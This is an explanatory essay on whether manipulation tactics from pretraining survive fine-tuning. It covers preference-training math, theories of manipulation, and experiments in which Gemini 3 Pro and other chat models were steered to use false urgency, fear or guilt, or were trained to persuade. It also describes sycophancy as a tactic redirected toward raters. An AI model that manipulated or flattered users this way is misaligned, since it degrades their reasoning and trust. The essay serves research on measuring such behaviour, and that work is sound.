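# Do persuasion and manipulation tactics learned in pretraining survive fine-tuning?

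## What would it mean for a persuasion tactic to survive fine-tuning?

A large language model is a program that predicts text. To make a chat assistant, developers train such a model in two broad rounds. In pretraining, it learns from trillions of words of web pages, books and code. In fine-tuning, a far smaller set of examples and judgements teaches it to answer questions. The pretraining text includes sales copy, propaganda and con artists' pitches, and the model learns to continue those too. It is still unsettled whether fine-tuning undoes what the model learned about persuasion in pretraining. No study has yet followed a full set of manipulation tactics from the raw model to the released assistant.

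Suppose someone gives a pretrained model, before any fine-tuning, the opening paragraphs of a sales letter for an online investing course. The model continues the letter by saying that only seven places remain and that the price doubles at midnight. It made up the shortage because letters of this kind usually claim one. Someone else asks an assistant fine-tuned from the same model whether the course is worth the money. The assistant gives a balanced answer that covers the likely benefits, the fees and a few cheaper alternatives, and warns about countdown offers. What happened to the false scarcity tactic during fine-tuning?

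The difference between the two models' responses may have nothing to do with whether the tactic survived, because one person supplied a letter to finish and the other asked a question. A fair test would give both models the same request. The assistant's warning about the countdown offer also suggests that it can still recognise how the trick works. The trick, false scarcity, is a persuasion tactic, a recognisable way of trying to change a belief or an action. It is manipulative because it works by impairing the reader's reasoning. To say whether it survived, we need to know what each round of training does and what kind of survival we mean.

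### From web text to assistant

In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or a piece of one, across a very large text collection. The resulting base model will continue a scam email as readily as a recipe. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting human text well requires modelling the people in it. In one of their examples, the base version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes a short story in which a man who wants a job gives a rival candidate a lukewarm reference. They propose that a base model can simulate a great many characters and that later training picks out and refines one of them, the Assistant, though they are unsure how complete this account is.

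Post-training, which is all training after pretraining, usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example replies. In preference training, the next stage, people or models standing in for them compare replies, and training makes the preferred ones more likely. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used this sequence to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The researchers ran SFT on about 13,000 prompts, collected rankings of model outputs for another 33,000, and used the rankings to train a reward model, a network that predicts the raters' preference as a single number. They then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce replies with high scores. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Direct Preference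 Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, now a common alternative, which pursues the same objective without a separate reward model by training directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a current recipe with more steps, used for a model family that the Allen Institute for AI released with its data and intermediate checkpoints. The models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on 100 billion tokens of selected material in "midtraining", then on 50 or 100 billion more to extend the length of text they can handle. SFT, DPO and a final stage of reinforcement learning followed. The team deliberately included instruction data in midtraining to prepare the models for these later stages. The Olmo 3 "base" model has therefore already seen a good deal of assistant-like text, and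 comparing it with the finished assistant will miss any effect that text had.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A persuasion tactic can survive fine-tuning as an ability the model still has or as a habit it still shows. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally distinguishes a capability, which is what a system can do, from a propensity, which is what it "tends" to do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a stricter definition of capability, under which a system can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Nobody has a clean test for whether a language model is trying, so in practice researchers look for a prompt, or a little extra training, that brings the ability out.

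A model can have an ability without tending to use it. Ouyang and colleagues report that GPT-3 could summarise code and answer questions about it when prompted carefully, but usually did not follow plain instructions to do so. Post-training changed this tendency far more obviously than the ability. A low score on a persuasion test can also reflect a model's tendencies rather than its skill. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system with strong communication skills that would do worse at persuasion tasks because it has little tendency to manipulate.

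Propensity also depends heavily on the conditions. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, had Google's Gemini 3 Pro argue public policy with human participants and used a second model to look for eight manipulative cues, among them false urgency or scarcity. When the instructions told Gemini to use such cues, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one. When the instructions gave it only a covert goal, and told it not to deceive, the figure was 8.8%. Both numbers describe one and the same model, so a bare statement that a model "is manipulative" means little until someone adds what it had been told to do. (Neither number measures efficacy, which is how far the conversation changes what people believe or do. In that study more cues often brought no more change.)

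### Removal, suppression, redirection

Fine-tuning could have done one of three things to the false scarcity in the sales letter. It may have removed the ability to use the tactic, so that no prompt brings it back. It may have suppressed the tactic, so that the model still has the ability but seldom uses it. Or it may have redirected what the model learned about winning people over toward winning over its raters. In that case, the model might never invent a deadline, yet flatter the user's business plan or state a shaky answer with great confidence, because raters scored such replies well. Sycophancy, which is accommodating a user's view without a good reason, is the obvious candidate for this kind of redirection.

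These possibilities predict different results in four kinds of test.

| Test | Removal | Suppression | Redirection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour on request | Fails, however good the prompt | May refuse a plain request, but succeeds with a better prompt | Often succeeds, depending on what raters rewarded |
| Unprompted behaviour | Absent | Rare | Frequent where it earns approval, rare elsewhere |
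| Internal representations | Nothing left that can produce the tactic | Intact but seldom active | Intact and active in new settings |
| Relearning | As slow as in a model that never learned the tactic | Fast, from few examples | Fast in the old setting, unnecessary in the new one |

No single row is enough to establish whether a tactic survived. A refusal is equally consistent with removal and suppression. The relearning test is more informative, but a strict version requires a comparison model that was never exposed to the tactic, which adds the cost of pretraining one. Internal evidence is also hard to interpret, because a model needs some representation of false scarcity just to warn people about it. Finding a trace therefore proves little unless the trace can still drive the behaviour.

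That catch also makes complete removal a strange goal. Rafailov and colleagues observe that a coding assistant should understand common programming mistakes so that it can correct them, but should lean towards good code when it writes its own. Developers likewise want an assistant that can recognise scams but does not run them, which amounts to suppression.

There is also some general reason to expect fine-tuning to suppress a tactic rather than remove it. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and Lubana, 2023) found that fine-tuning rarely altered the models' underlying capabilities. It mostly added a thin "wrapper" over them, and further training on a task that needed a wrapped capability revived it within a few steps. The tasks were artificial and very different from writing sales letters, so this is only weak evidence about persuasion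 tactics.

Fine-tuning may also affect some tactics differently from others. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied persona vectors, directions in a model's internal activations that correspond to character traits. They added these vectors to Olmo 3 at successive stages of training and measured how much more of each trait appeared. SFT weakened the effect only for "impolite", while the effect for "evil" and "sycophantic" dropped with DPO. These are broad traits, so applying the result to particular tactics is an inference, but fine-tuning could make fear appeals rare, turn flattery to a new use, and leave unchanged some obscure trick that no rater ever saw.

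### What preference training does to the frequency of a tactic

Preference training has a standard objective, and its ideal result takes one line to write down. In the form that Rafailov and colleagues give, training looks for the model that maximises

average reward − β × divergence from the starting model.

The reward is the score the reward model gives a reply. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average, over the new model's replies, of the logarithm of the ratio of each reply's new probability to its old one, and it is zero if nothing has changed. Developers choose β, and a higher value penalizes divergence more heavily. The starting model is normally the SFT model, so the old probabilities already reflect whatever SFT did to a tactic.

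At the best trade-off, shifting a little probability from one reply to another cannot improve the total. For that to hold, reward − β × log(new/old) must come out the same for every reply to a given prompt. Rearranging gives

new probability = old probability × exp(reward/β) ÷ Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this as an update of beliefs, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They also point out what happens if one drops the penalty: the ideal model then puts all its probability on the highest-scoring reply and produces nothing else. The penalty keeps an assistant fluent and varied, and it does so by tying the assistant to the model it came from, bad habits included.

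Suppose that for some kind of prompt, 2% of the starting model's replies use false scarcity, and that these replies all score 1 point higher or all score 1 point lower than the others. In the preference model that Rafailov and colleagues use, a 1-point gap means that raters pick the higher-scoring reply about 73% of the time. Let β be 0.25. Z cancels when we compare two groups of replies, so training multiplies the odds of the tactic by exp(1/0.25) = exp(4) ≈ 54.6 if those replies score higher, and divides the odds by the same factor if they score lower. The starting odds are 2 to 98, or about 0.0204.

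If raters like the tactic, the odds rise to 1.11 and the tactic appears in about 53% of replies. If they dislike it, the odds fall to 0.00037 and it appears in about 0.04% of replies, or roughly one in 2,700.

The first figure shows how redirection could happen without anyone intending it, since a moderate preference among raters is enough to make a rare habit the most common way of answering. The second shows suppression. The tactic has almost disappeared, but people use assistants so much that one reply in 2,700 still adds up to many replies.

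Both figures are sensitive to β. At β = 1, the same preference moves the 2% only to about 5% if it favors the tactic, or 0.7% if it goes against it. At β = 0.1, the results are 99.8% and roughly one in a million. Repeated training acts like a lower β. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives that, in the ideal case, k rounds of training, each starting from the model produced by the last, are equivalent to dividing β by k. In the example above, two rounds would bring the unwelcome tactic down to about one reply in 150,000.

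The formula also applies to each prompt separately, which matters for tests of behaviour on request. If 90% of the starting model's replies to an outright request for a high-pressure sales email use false scarcity, then with the same penalty and the original β of 0.25, 14% of the fine-tuned model's replies to that request will still use it. The same penalty can therefore produce a model that almost never uses the tactic unprompted but uses it fairly often when asked.

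With any finite reward, the tactic's share of replies never reaches zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states the general result that if the starting model gives every output some probability, the ideal solution does too. Korbak and colleagues describe how to avoid this by replacing the standard objective with one whose target gives forbidden replies no weight. A model trained towards that target might still fall short of it.

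Real training also falls short of the standard optimum. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that many practical algorithms optimise only approximations of the objective. Korbak and colleagues point out that the ideal distribution may be impossible for an actual network to represent. The reward model is also an imperfect proxy for what raters want. In reinforcement learning, the model gets feedback only on replies it produces, so a tactic too rare to appear during training is not directly rewarded or penalised. The 53% and 0.04% figures show the direction and rough strength of the pressure, but they are not forecasts for a particular assistant.

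The formula also describes only the probabilities of outputs, not what happens inside the model. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to train GPT-2, a small and very old model, to avoid toxic language. Its toxicity score on a set of provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208. They then looked at the weights they had earlier identified as promoting toxic words and found them practically unchanged. The rest of the network had shifted very slightly, just enough to activate those weights less often. They describe the capabilities as "not removed, but rather bypassed", which they could not have learned from the lower toxicity score alone.

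## How is manipulation told apart from legitimate persuasion, and how is it measured?

The GPT-2 experiment could track toxicity with a score because toxic words are visible in the text. Manipulation is harder to score because the same words can be honest or manipulative. "Only seven places remain" is useful news if it's true and a trick if the writer made the number up. To find out whether fine-tuning changed how often a model uses such tricks, researchers have to define manipulation and then find something they can count. Philosophers still disagree about the definition. In its Gemini 3 Pro study, Google DeepMind counted both the model's tactics and the changes in people's beliefs and actions.

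### Faulty states of mind and hidden influence

Most accounts place manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, describe rational persuasion as offering reasons that the other person can evaluate. Coercion leaves the person only one sensible option. Robert Noggle (2018, revised 2026), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Manipulation*, sorts most theories of manipulation by whether they stress bypassing reason, trickery or pressure.

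Noggle's own account, from 1996, treats manipulation as a form of trickery. In this account, a belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to whatever matters most for the choice at hand. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of these standards. The invented shortage in the sales letter does this twice, by creating a false belief about the number of places and an unjustified sense of hurry. The account also covers tactics that involve no lie, such as a guilt trip that makes someone feel guiltier than they should.

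The theory that manipulation is a form of trickery has trouble accounting for plain pressure, such as a teenager nagging for a new phone, because nobody is tricked. In 2025 Noggle widened the theory so that manipulation means inducing any kind of mistake, including giving in against one's own better judgement. It is not yet clear whether this will convince other philosophers. They also disagree about whether the manipulator must regard the induced belief or emotion as faulty, or whether it only has to be faulty in fact. The two standards usually agree for human manipulators, but it is unclear what would count as a language model's own view.

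Susser and colleagues instead define manipulation by its covertness, writing that "manipulation is hidden influence". The manipulator intentionally exploits a weakness in how someone makes decisions, in a way that the person does not notice and could not easily notice. The sales letter also fits this definition, since readers know that it is selling something but not that the shortage is fictional. An obvious objection is that guilt trips and nagging are easy to notice. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) raises the same objection and treats covertness as a good but imperfect proxy for manipulation. Susser and colleagues suspect that people who guilt-trip openly have usually tried to hide the tactic and failed, and argue that an influence we can see becomes one more thing for us to weigh. This reply is fair for some guilt trips, but it does not help much with the teenager, who often gets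 the phone without hiding anything.

Some experimental evidence suggests that hiding matters. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from a chatbot that was pursuing a harmful hidden objective. For some of them, the interface named the manipulative tactics as they appeared and explained the incentives behind them, and their beliefs shifted 78% less towards the chatbot's objective. The hidden-influence account predicts a drop like this, but so does Noggle's, because explaining a tactic can also correct the false belief or unwarranted fear it produced. Both groups talked to a manipulative chatbot, so some of the drop may also come from distrust of anything that carries a warning.

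Some philosophers have given up on a single definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shlomo Cohen sees manipulation as a cluster of features, none of them necessary, with no sharp boundary. The entry also reports Anne Barnhill's suggestion that, for many practical purposes, we should identify the specific feature that prompts the complaint and ask whether that kind of influence is a problem. People who build tests for AI systems have mostly done something similar.

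### A list of tactics, and two kinds of harm

The list used in the Google DeepMind study comes from El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. They define both rationally persuasive and manipulative output as likely to shape or change what people believe, prefer or do. Rationally persuasive output does this by giving relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative output does it by exploiting mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. They acknowledge that the two can be hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite good evidence for exercise while also shaming the client's body.

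They then sort 37 features of AI systems under six mechanisms and rank the mechanisms by risk. Deception and outright manipulative strategies, such as gaslighting and fearmongering, rank highest. Trust-building, which includes flattery and sycophancy, ranks in the middle, as do changes to how choices are presented. Personalisation ranks lowest because a personalised message can still give someone a reason, such as telling a hurried traveller that the train is faster than the car.

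El-Sayed and colleagues also separate process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is the damage that manipulation itself does to a person's autonomy or reasoning, while outcome harm is the damage that follows from the new belief or action. In their view, rational persuasion causes no process harm, but it can still lead to outcome harm, as when someone takes sound advice to eat better and develops an eating disorder. An assistant that uses invented statistics to frighten someone into quitting smoking causes process harm, even though the person may live longer as a result.

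*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so a loss of autonomy has to be shown empirically. If that is right, counting manipulative sentences shows that a model attempted something objectionable, but not that anyone lost autonomy as a result.

### A warning, a list of facts and a false argument

Suppose a doctor tells a heavy smoker, truthfully and in gruesome detail, what lung cancer does to the body. Under theories that treat every non-rational influence as manipulation, this counts as manipulation, which seems wrong. It doesn't count under Noggle's 1996 account, because the fear fits the danger, or under the hidden-influence account, because the doctor conceals nothing. El-Sayed and colleagues define fearmongering as exaggerating or inventing dangers, so the doctor's description wouldn't qualify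 as that either. Applying their test requires knowing how big the danger really is. This is easy for smoking, but whether "millions of people will lose their health insurance" is a warning or fearmongering depends on a forecast.

An investment fund's brochure might accurately list the fund's five best years and leave out the rest. On Noggle's account, this can manipulate readers by drawing their attention away from what matters most. El-Sayed and colleagues list it as cherry-picking. On the hidden-influence account, much depends on whether readers could easily notice the omission. It also seems to matter a great deal what kind of source readers think they are reading. A defence lawyer's one-sided closing speech misleads few people because nobody expects it to be balanced. Someone who asks an assistant for neutral advice and gets the same selection of facts is more likely to be misled.

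Accounts of manipulation differ on whether a fluent false argument counts as manipulative. Suppose an assistant explains with complete confidence that a supplement cures insomnia, and describes a biological mechanism that does not exist. A person who sincerely believed this would be mistaken but not manipulative on any view that requires an intention to mislead. If an objectively faulty belief is enough, the argument is manipulative whoever gives it. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition would also cover it if it misrepresents information in a way likely to degrade the listener's decision.

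### Does a model have to mean it?

Many theories of manipulation require some intention on the manipulator's part, and it is far from obvious that language models have any. Some human cases already strain this requirement. In an example from Kate Manne, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a woman gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts work as a guilt trip, although she never consciously plans one. Marcia Baron argues that wanting to get one's way, together with recklessness about the means, is enough to satisfy the intention requirement.

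The entry sets out several options for machines. We could drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional. We could keep it and conclude that machines never manipulate, which many people will find hard to accept about a system that flatters and frightens its users into buying things. We could say that machines manipulate only in a looser sense. Or we could follow Michael Klenk and define manipulation as influencing someone without caring whether the method reveals good reasons to them, which a machine might do as readily as a person. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests looking for the intention elsewhere, such as in the designer, the product or the user, or asking whether the effect was foreseeable, as negligence law does.

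Another option is to use a less demanding definition of "intent". In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. This would distinguish a model that reasons that fear will close the sale from one that produces a frightening sentence because similar texts contained one. Applying this definition would require good evidence about the model's reasoning, which a transcript alone may not provide.

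*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) treats intent as one of four aspects of manipulation, alongside incentives, covertness and harm. Incentives are the most useful of these for anyone who cannot see inside a model. An analyst draws a causal diagram that shows what the system's choices affect and what its reward depends on. If changing a person's mind would increase the system's reward, it has an incentive to do so, whether or not it intends to. The incentive is weak if the system can hardly influence people, since trying would gain it little. A model in preference training has some incentive to influence its raters because their approval is the source of its reward, but this does not establish that it learned to manipulate them.

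The other way to avoid the problem is to use observable cues, which are pieces of text that fit the description of a manipulative tactic. A reader can label them without deciding what the model intended. This is especially useful for comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. A base model that completes a dishonest sales letter for a course has no obvious intent to manipulate the reader, while a fine-tuned assistant told to sell the course might seem to. A definition based on intent could therefore find more manipulation in the assistant even if both wrote the same letter.

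### The EU's test of significant harm

Akbulut and colleagues read Article 5 of the EU's AI Act as banning subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only when they cause, or are likely to cause, "significant harm". The earlier draft that El-Sayed and colleagues quote covered techniques that either aimed to distort people's behaviour or had that effect, so lack of intent would not have been a complete defence. That draft also required that the resulting decision cause, or be likely to cause, significant harm.

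An invented deadline that gets a reader to pay for a mediocre investing course might not cause harm on that scale, and it does no harm to a reader who sees through it. *Manipulation and the AI Act* points out that harms too small to notice, such as an evening spent scrolling instead of doing laundry, can add up to years of lost time.

Google DeepMind's researchers chose a lower threshold partly because experiments cannot ethically inflict significant harm on participants. They also argue that slight harm to individuals may be large across a society, and that tests before release can capture what a model does more reliably than what will happen to its users. A threshold of significant harm is much too high for finding out whether a tactic survived fine-tuning, because most uses of the tactic would never reach it, though a regulator deciding what to punish may have good reasons for it.

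### Google DeepMind's experiment

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people, one for each combination of three domains (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India). They randomly assigned participants to three groups of about equal size. Two groups discussed a topic with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. The researchers gave Gemini a covert goal in both groups, but told it to use manipulative cues in one ("explicit steering") and not to deceive in the other ("non-explicit steering"). The control group turned over information cards instead of talking to the model.

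In the policy studies, an American participant might rate their support for ending federal funding of public broadcasters on a scale from 0 to 100. Gemini then argued for one side, or the participant read six cards arguing for it. The participant gave a second rating, and could then sign a matching petition and donate part of a $3 bonus to a campaign group that the researchers had made up. In finance, participants divided $1,000 of imaginary money between a safe fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake a real bonus on their choice. In health, they chose between two fictitious supplements and could trade some of their bonus for a trial supply. The researchers told participants afterwards what had been made up.

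The cards were as one-sided as Gemini, which makes this a demanding comparison. The results measure what a conversation added to the cards, not what it added to balanced information or none.

The team counted manipulation by looking for eight cues from the earlier taxonomy: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, pressure to conform, false promises, false urgency or scarcity, maligning an out-group, making people doubt their own perception, and making them doubt the people and institutions around them. El-Sayed and colleagues' longer list also includes flattery, sycophancy and cherry-picking, but the eight cues leave these out, and none covers false factual claims in general. The count could therefore miss the smooth argument for the useless supplement. It could also miss redirection, such as an assistant replacing false deadlines with flattery.

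A language model with a few worked examples in its prompt did the labelling, but only for public policy. On clear cases annotated by outside experts, this judge was right 94.8% of the time and caught 93.8% of the cues. The researchers then built a harder set from replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, which left out the obvious negatives. The judge's accuracy against two human labellers fell to 57.3% on this set. In a small further check, experts' agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.15 with the judge and −0.046 with lay labellers. Akbulut and colleagues take the 0.15 as a sign that the judge identifies the cues more consistently than lay readers do. Perhaps it does, but 0.15 is very poor agreement, which suggests that nobody labels borderline cases reliably.

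Fear, maligning and guilt were the most common cues. The overall rates, 30.3% under explicit steering and 8.8% with only a covert goal, are shares of replies, whereas people have whole conversations. If each reply were independent of the others, the chance that a five-reply conversation contains at least one cue would be

1 − (1 − 0.303)⁵ ≈ 84% under explicit steering, and

1 − (1 − 0.088)⁵ ≈ 37% with only a covert goal.

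Independence between replies is a strong assumption. A model that has frightened someone once may well do it again in the next reply, which would concentrate the cues in fewer conversations. The share of covert-goal conversations containing any cue would be only 8.8% if the cues clustered completely and 44% if they were spread as thinly as possible. Even so, a rate that sounds low per reply can mean that a sizable share of users encounter the tactic.

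### What moved people, and where

The researchers report effects as odds ratios, meaning the odds of an outcome after talking to Gemini divided by the odds after reading the cards. A ratio of 1 means no difference. A belief counted as "strengthened" if it moved at least half the remaining distance towards the end of the scale it started nearer to, and as "flipped" if it crossed the midpoint to the side that Gemini or the cards promoted. In each cell below, the first figure is for explicit steering and the second is for the covert goal alone.

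| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Belief flipped | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Agreed to a petition or advice session | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Committed money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

In public policy, both versions of Gemini had larger effects than the cards on beliefs and petitions, but not reliably on donations. In finance, they had much larger effects on beliefs and also got more people to stake their bonus. In health, by contrast, the version with explicit steering flipped more beliefs than the cards did, the version given only the covert goal strengthened fewer, and neither changed what people did.

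Under explicit steering by Gemini, 49% of eligible finance participants strengthened their belief, compared with 59% in health. The ratio to the cards-only baseline is much higher in finance because only 17% strengthened their belief with the cards alone, compared with 58% in health. The difference in ratios is therefore weak evidence that Gemini is more persuasive about finance. The health cards were fictional reviews from other users, which people may have found more convincing than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards. Participants also rated Gemini as less knowledgeable and more repetitive in health, possibly because its safety training made it stick closely to the information in its instructions.

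Results also varied by country, with Indian participants differing from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. In policy and health, Indian participants were more willing to sign, pay or seek advice, although fewer of them had strengthened their beliefs.

### Why more cues did not mean more change

Public policy is the only domain with both measurements. In that domain, Gemini's replies contained cues more than three times as often under explicit steering, but none of the four outcomes differed reliably between the two Gemini groups. Across all three domains, explicit steering did reliably better in three of twelve comparisons, one in finance and two in health.

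Part of the explanation may be that the cues had opposite correlations with persuasion. Participants tended to change less towards Gemini's goal in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and to change their beliefs more in those that maligned an out-group or cast doubt on sources around the participant. A total that adds these cues together could therefore rise without anyone being persuaded. The correlations do not prove that appeals to fear backfire, because Gemini may have used them when a participant was already resisting, and the researchers did not correct for the number of tests they ran.

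Both versions of Gemini also argued their case throughout, and if those arguments caused most of the persuasion, extra cues would have added little. The eight cues leave out other tactics that either version may have used. A judge that is unreliable on borderline cases also makes any relationship between cues and persuasion harder to detect. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because it did not randomize individual cues. Until one does, a fall in a model's cue rate after fine-tuning is evidence that it attempts manipulation less often, but only weak evidence that it has become less able to change minds.

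### What classifiers, simulated users and people can each show

Classifiers such as the DeepMind judge are well suited to comparing stages of training because they are inexpensive to run and can label any text, including a base model's continuation of a sales letter. The propaganda-technique detector and the DarkBench benchmark, both discussed later, also label text. A classifier can measure how often a model produces recognisable tactics under given conditions, but not whether those tactics work. It will also miss tactics that are not on the list it was given or that depend on facts outside the text.

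Some evaluations use a second model to play the user in a conversation. Researchers can then see how the model being tested adapts over several turns, and can give it instructions that would be unacceptable with real participants. The Attempt to Persuade Evaluation uses this set-up to record whether a model tries to persuade at all. El-Sayed and colleagues mention an OpenAI game in which one model must get another to say a secret word without arousing suspicion.

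The Google DeepMind team also ran conversations with simulated users who varied in expertise and stubbornness. Cue rates were 64.5% under explicit steering and 22.3% with only a covert goal. The two conditions ranked in the same order as with people, but both rates were more than twice as high. Akbulut and colleagues attribute the gap to simulated users behaving differently from real ones. In a control condition, Gemini just helped the user decide. The judge flagged 1.9% of those replies, so its false positives are rare, at least in neutral text. These rates don't measure how many real people would have changed their minds.

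Only experiments with people can measure that. These experiments are slow and expensive, must keep the stakes low, and usually measure belief change only within a single session. They also cannot attribute the change to manipulation unless the comparison group hears an honest case for the same conclusion. Google DeepMind's covert-goal group is close to such a comparison group, but 8.8% of its replies still contained manipulative cues, which is one reason the team calls its measure "persuasive" rather than "manipulative" efficacy. Base models are especially awkward to test this way because they may write the participant's lines as well as their own. Researchers could still have base models and assistants each write a version of the same sales letter, then show readers both versions and a third, honest letter for comparison.

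## How persuasive are language models, and which tactics do the work?

In experiments with paid participants, a conversation of about ten minutes with a chatbot can shift political opinions by roughly ten points on a 100-point scale. Models persuade best by supplying many factual claims, and less well with stories or moral appeals. Developers may train an assistant to stop inventing deadlines, but they are very unlikely to train it to stop giving facts, so fine-tuning will probably leave the most effective tactic in place.

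The main evidence comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and several universities ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, talked to a model instructed to persuade them of one side, and then rated the statement again. They had to stay for only two turns to be paid, but conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final opinions between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

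GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Hackenburg and colleagues call their comparison condition "Base", but all the models in it had further training after pretraining. Some were open models that the team had tuned on 100,000 ordinary chat conversations, and the rest were commercial assistants as their developers supplied them. The study can therefore show what happens when someone trains or prompts a chat model to persuade, but not whether turning a base model into an assistant makes it more or less persuasive.

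### Training a chat model to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues tried two training methods. For supervised fine-tuning, they selected about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment and trained two Llama models, which are open models from Meta, to imitate them. For the other method, they trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to serve as a reward model. It predicted how persuasive a reply would be, given the conversation so far, rather than what raters would prefer. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies (20 in the third experiment), the reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

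Imitation added 0.26 points to the Llama models' effect, which could easily be chance. Choosing replies with the reward model added 2.32 points. The smaller, 8-billion-parameter Llama model went from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. This is apparently the gain of up to 51% from post-training reported in the abstract. It is unclear why imitation added so little. Perhaps many of the successful conversations succeeded because the participant was easy to persuade, so they contained little worth copying.

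The reward model's success says something about what the chat-tuned models could already do. Picking the best of 12 replies doesn't change the model that writes them, so every winning reply was one that the model sometimes wrote anyway. Suppose again that 2% of a model's replies use false scarcity, and that the reward model always ranks those replies first. The participant then sees the tactic whenever at least one of the 12 candidates contains it, which happens with probability

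1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 21.5%.

With 20 candidates, the figure is about 33%. Selection can multiply a tactic's frequency by at most the number of candidates, and it can't produce a tactic the model never uses. The extra 2.32 points came from ability the model already had but rarely showed in ordinary sampling.

The same procedure increased the persuasiveness of commercial assistants much less, by 0.63 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these assistants' replies may vary less, so selecting among them with the reward model would make little difference. If so, commercial post-training narrowed the range of replies, but not necessarily to less persuasive ones.

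### Size, personalisation and the two versions of GPT-4o

Larger models were slightly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in pretraining computation was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points across all the models, and 1.8 points among those given identical chat tuning. Among the commercial assistants, the researchers found no reliable relationship between size and persuasiveness.

Personalisation mattered even less, despite long-standing worries about political microtargeting. The team gave the models each participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in the later experiments also data such as age, education and party. This added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point.

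The most relevant comparison for fine-tuning is between two versions of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although outsiders believe the two are the same size and differ in post-training. That gain is larger than the study's trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in computation. OpenAI has not explained what it changed, and there is no sign that it was trying to make GPT-4o better at political argument. Still, this is some evidence that a developer's general post-training can make an assistant considerably more persuasive.

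### Facts against stories and moral appeals

Hackenburg and colleagues also randomly assigned one of eight prompts to each conversation. One was only an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Five others each prescribed a single strategy: providing facts and evidence, telling stories, pointing out that other people agreed, connecting the issue to the listener's moral values, or drawing out the listener's views before arguing (deep canvassing). Another was modelled on parliamentary debate, and the last described all the strategies and let the model choose.

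The information prompt moved opinions the most, by 10.6 points, which was 27% more than the 8.3 points for the plain instruction to be persuasive. The next-best prompt beat the plain instruction by 1.4 points. Moral appeals and deep canvassing, both recognised psychological techniques, did worse than the plain instruction.

The researchers then had GPT-4o count the checkable claims in each conversation. Its counts agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. Prompts that produced more claims were also more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per additional claim. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion across all conditions, and 75% among the commercial assistants.

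This is good evidence that information matters, but it doesn't prove that the claims themselves change minds. The experiment randomised the prompts, not the number of claims, and a prompt that asks for evidence may also make a reply more confident or better organised. The correlation between claims and persuasion across prompts was 0.76, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99.

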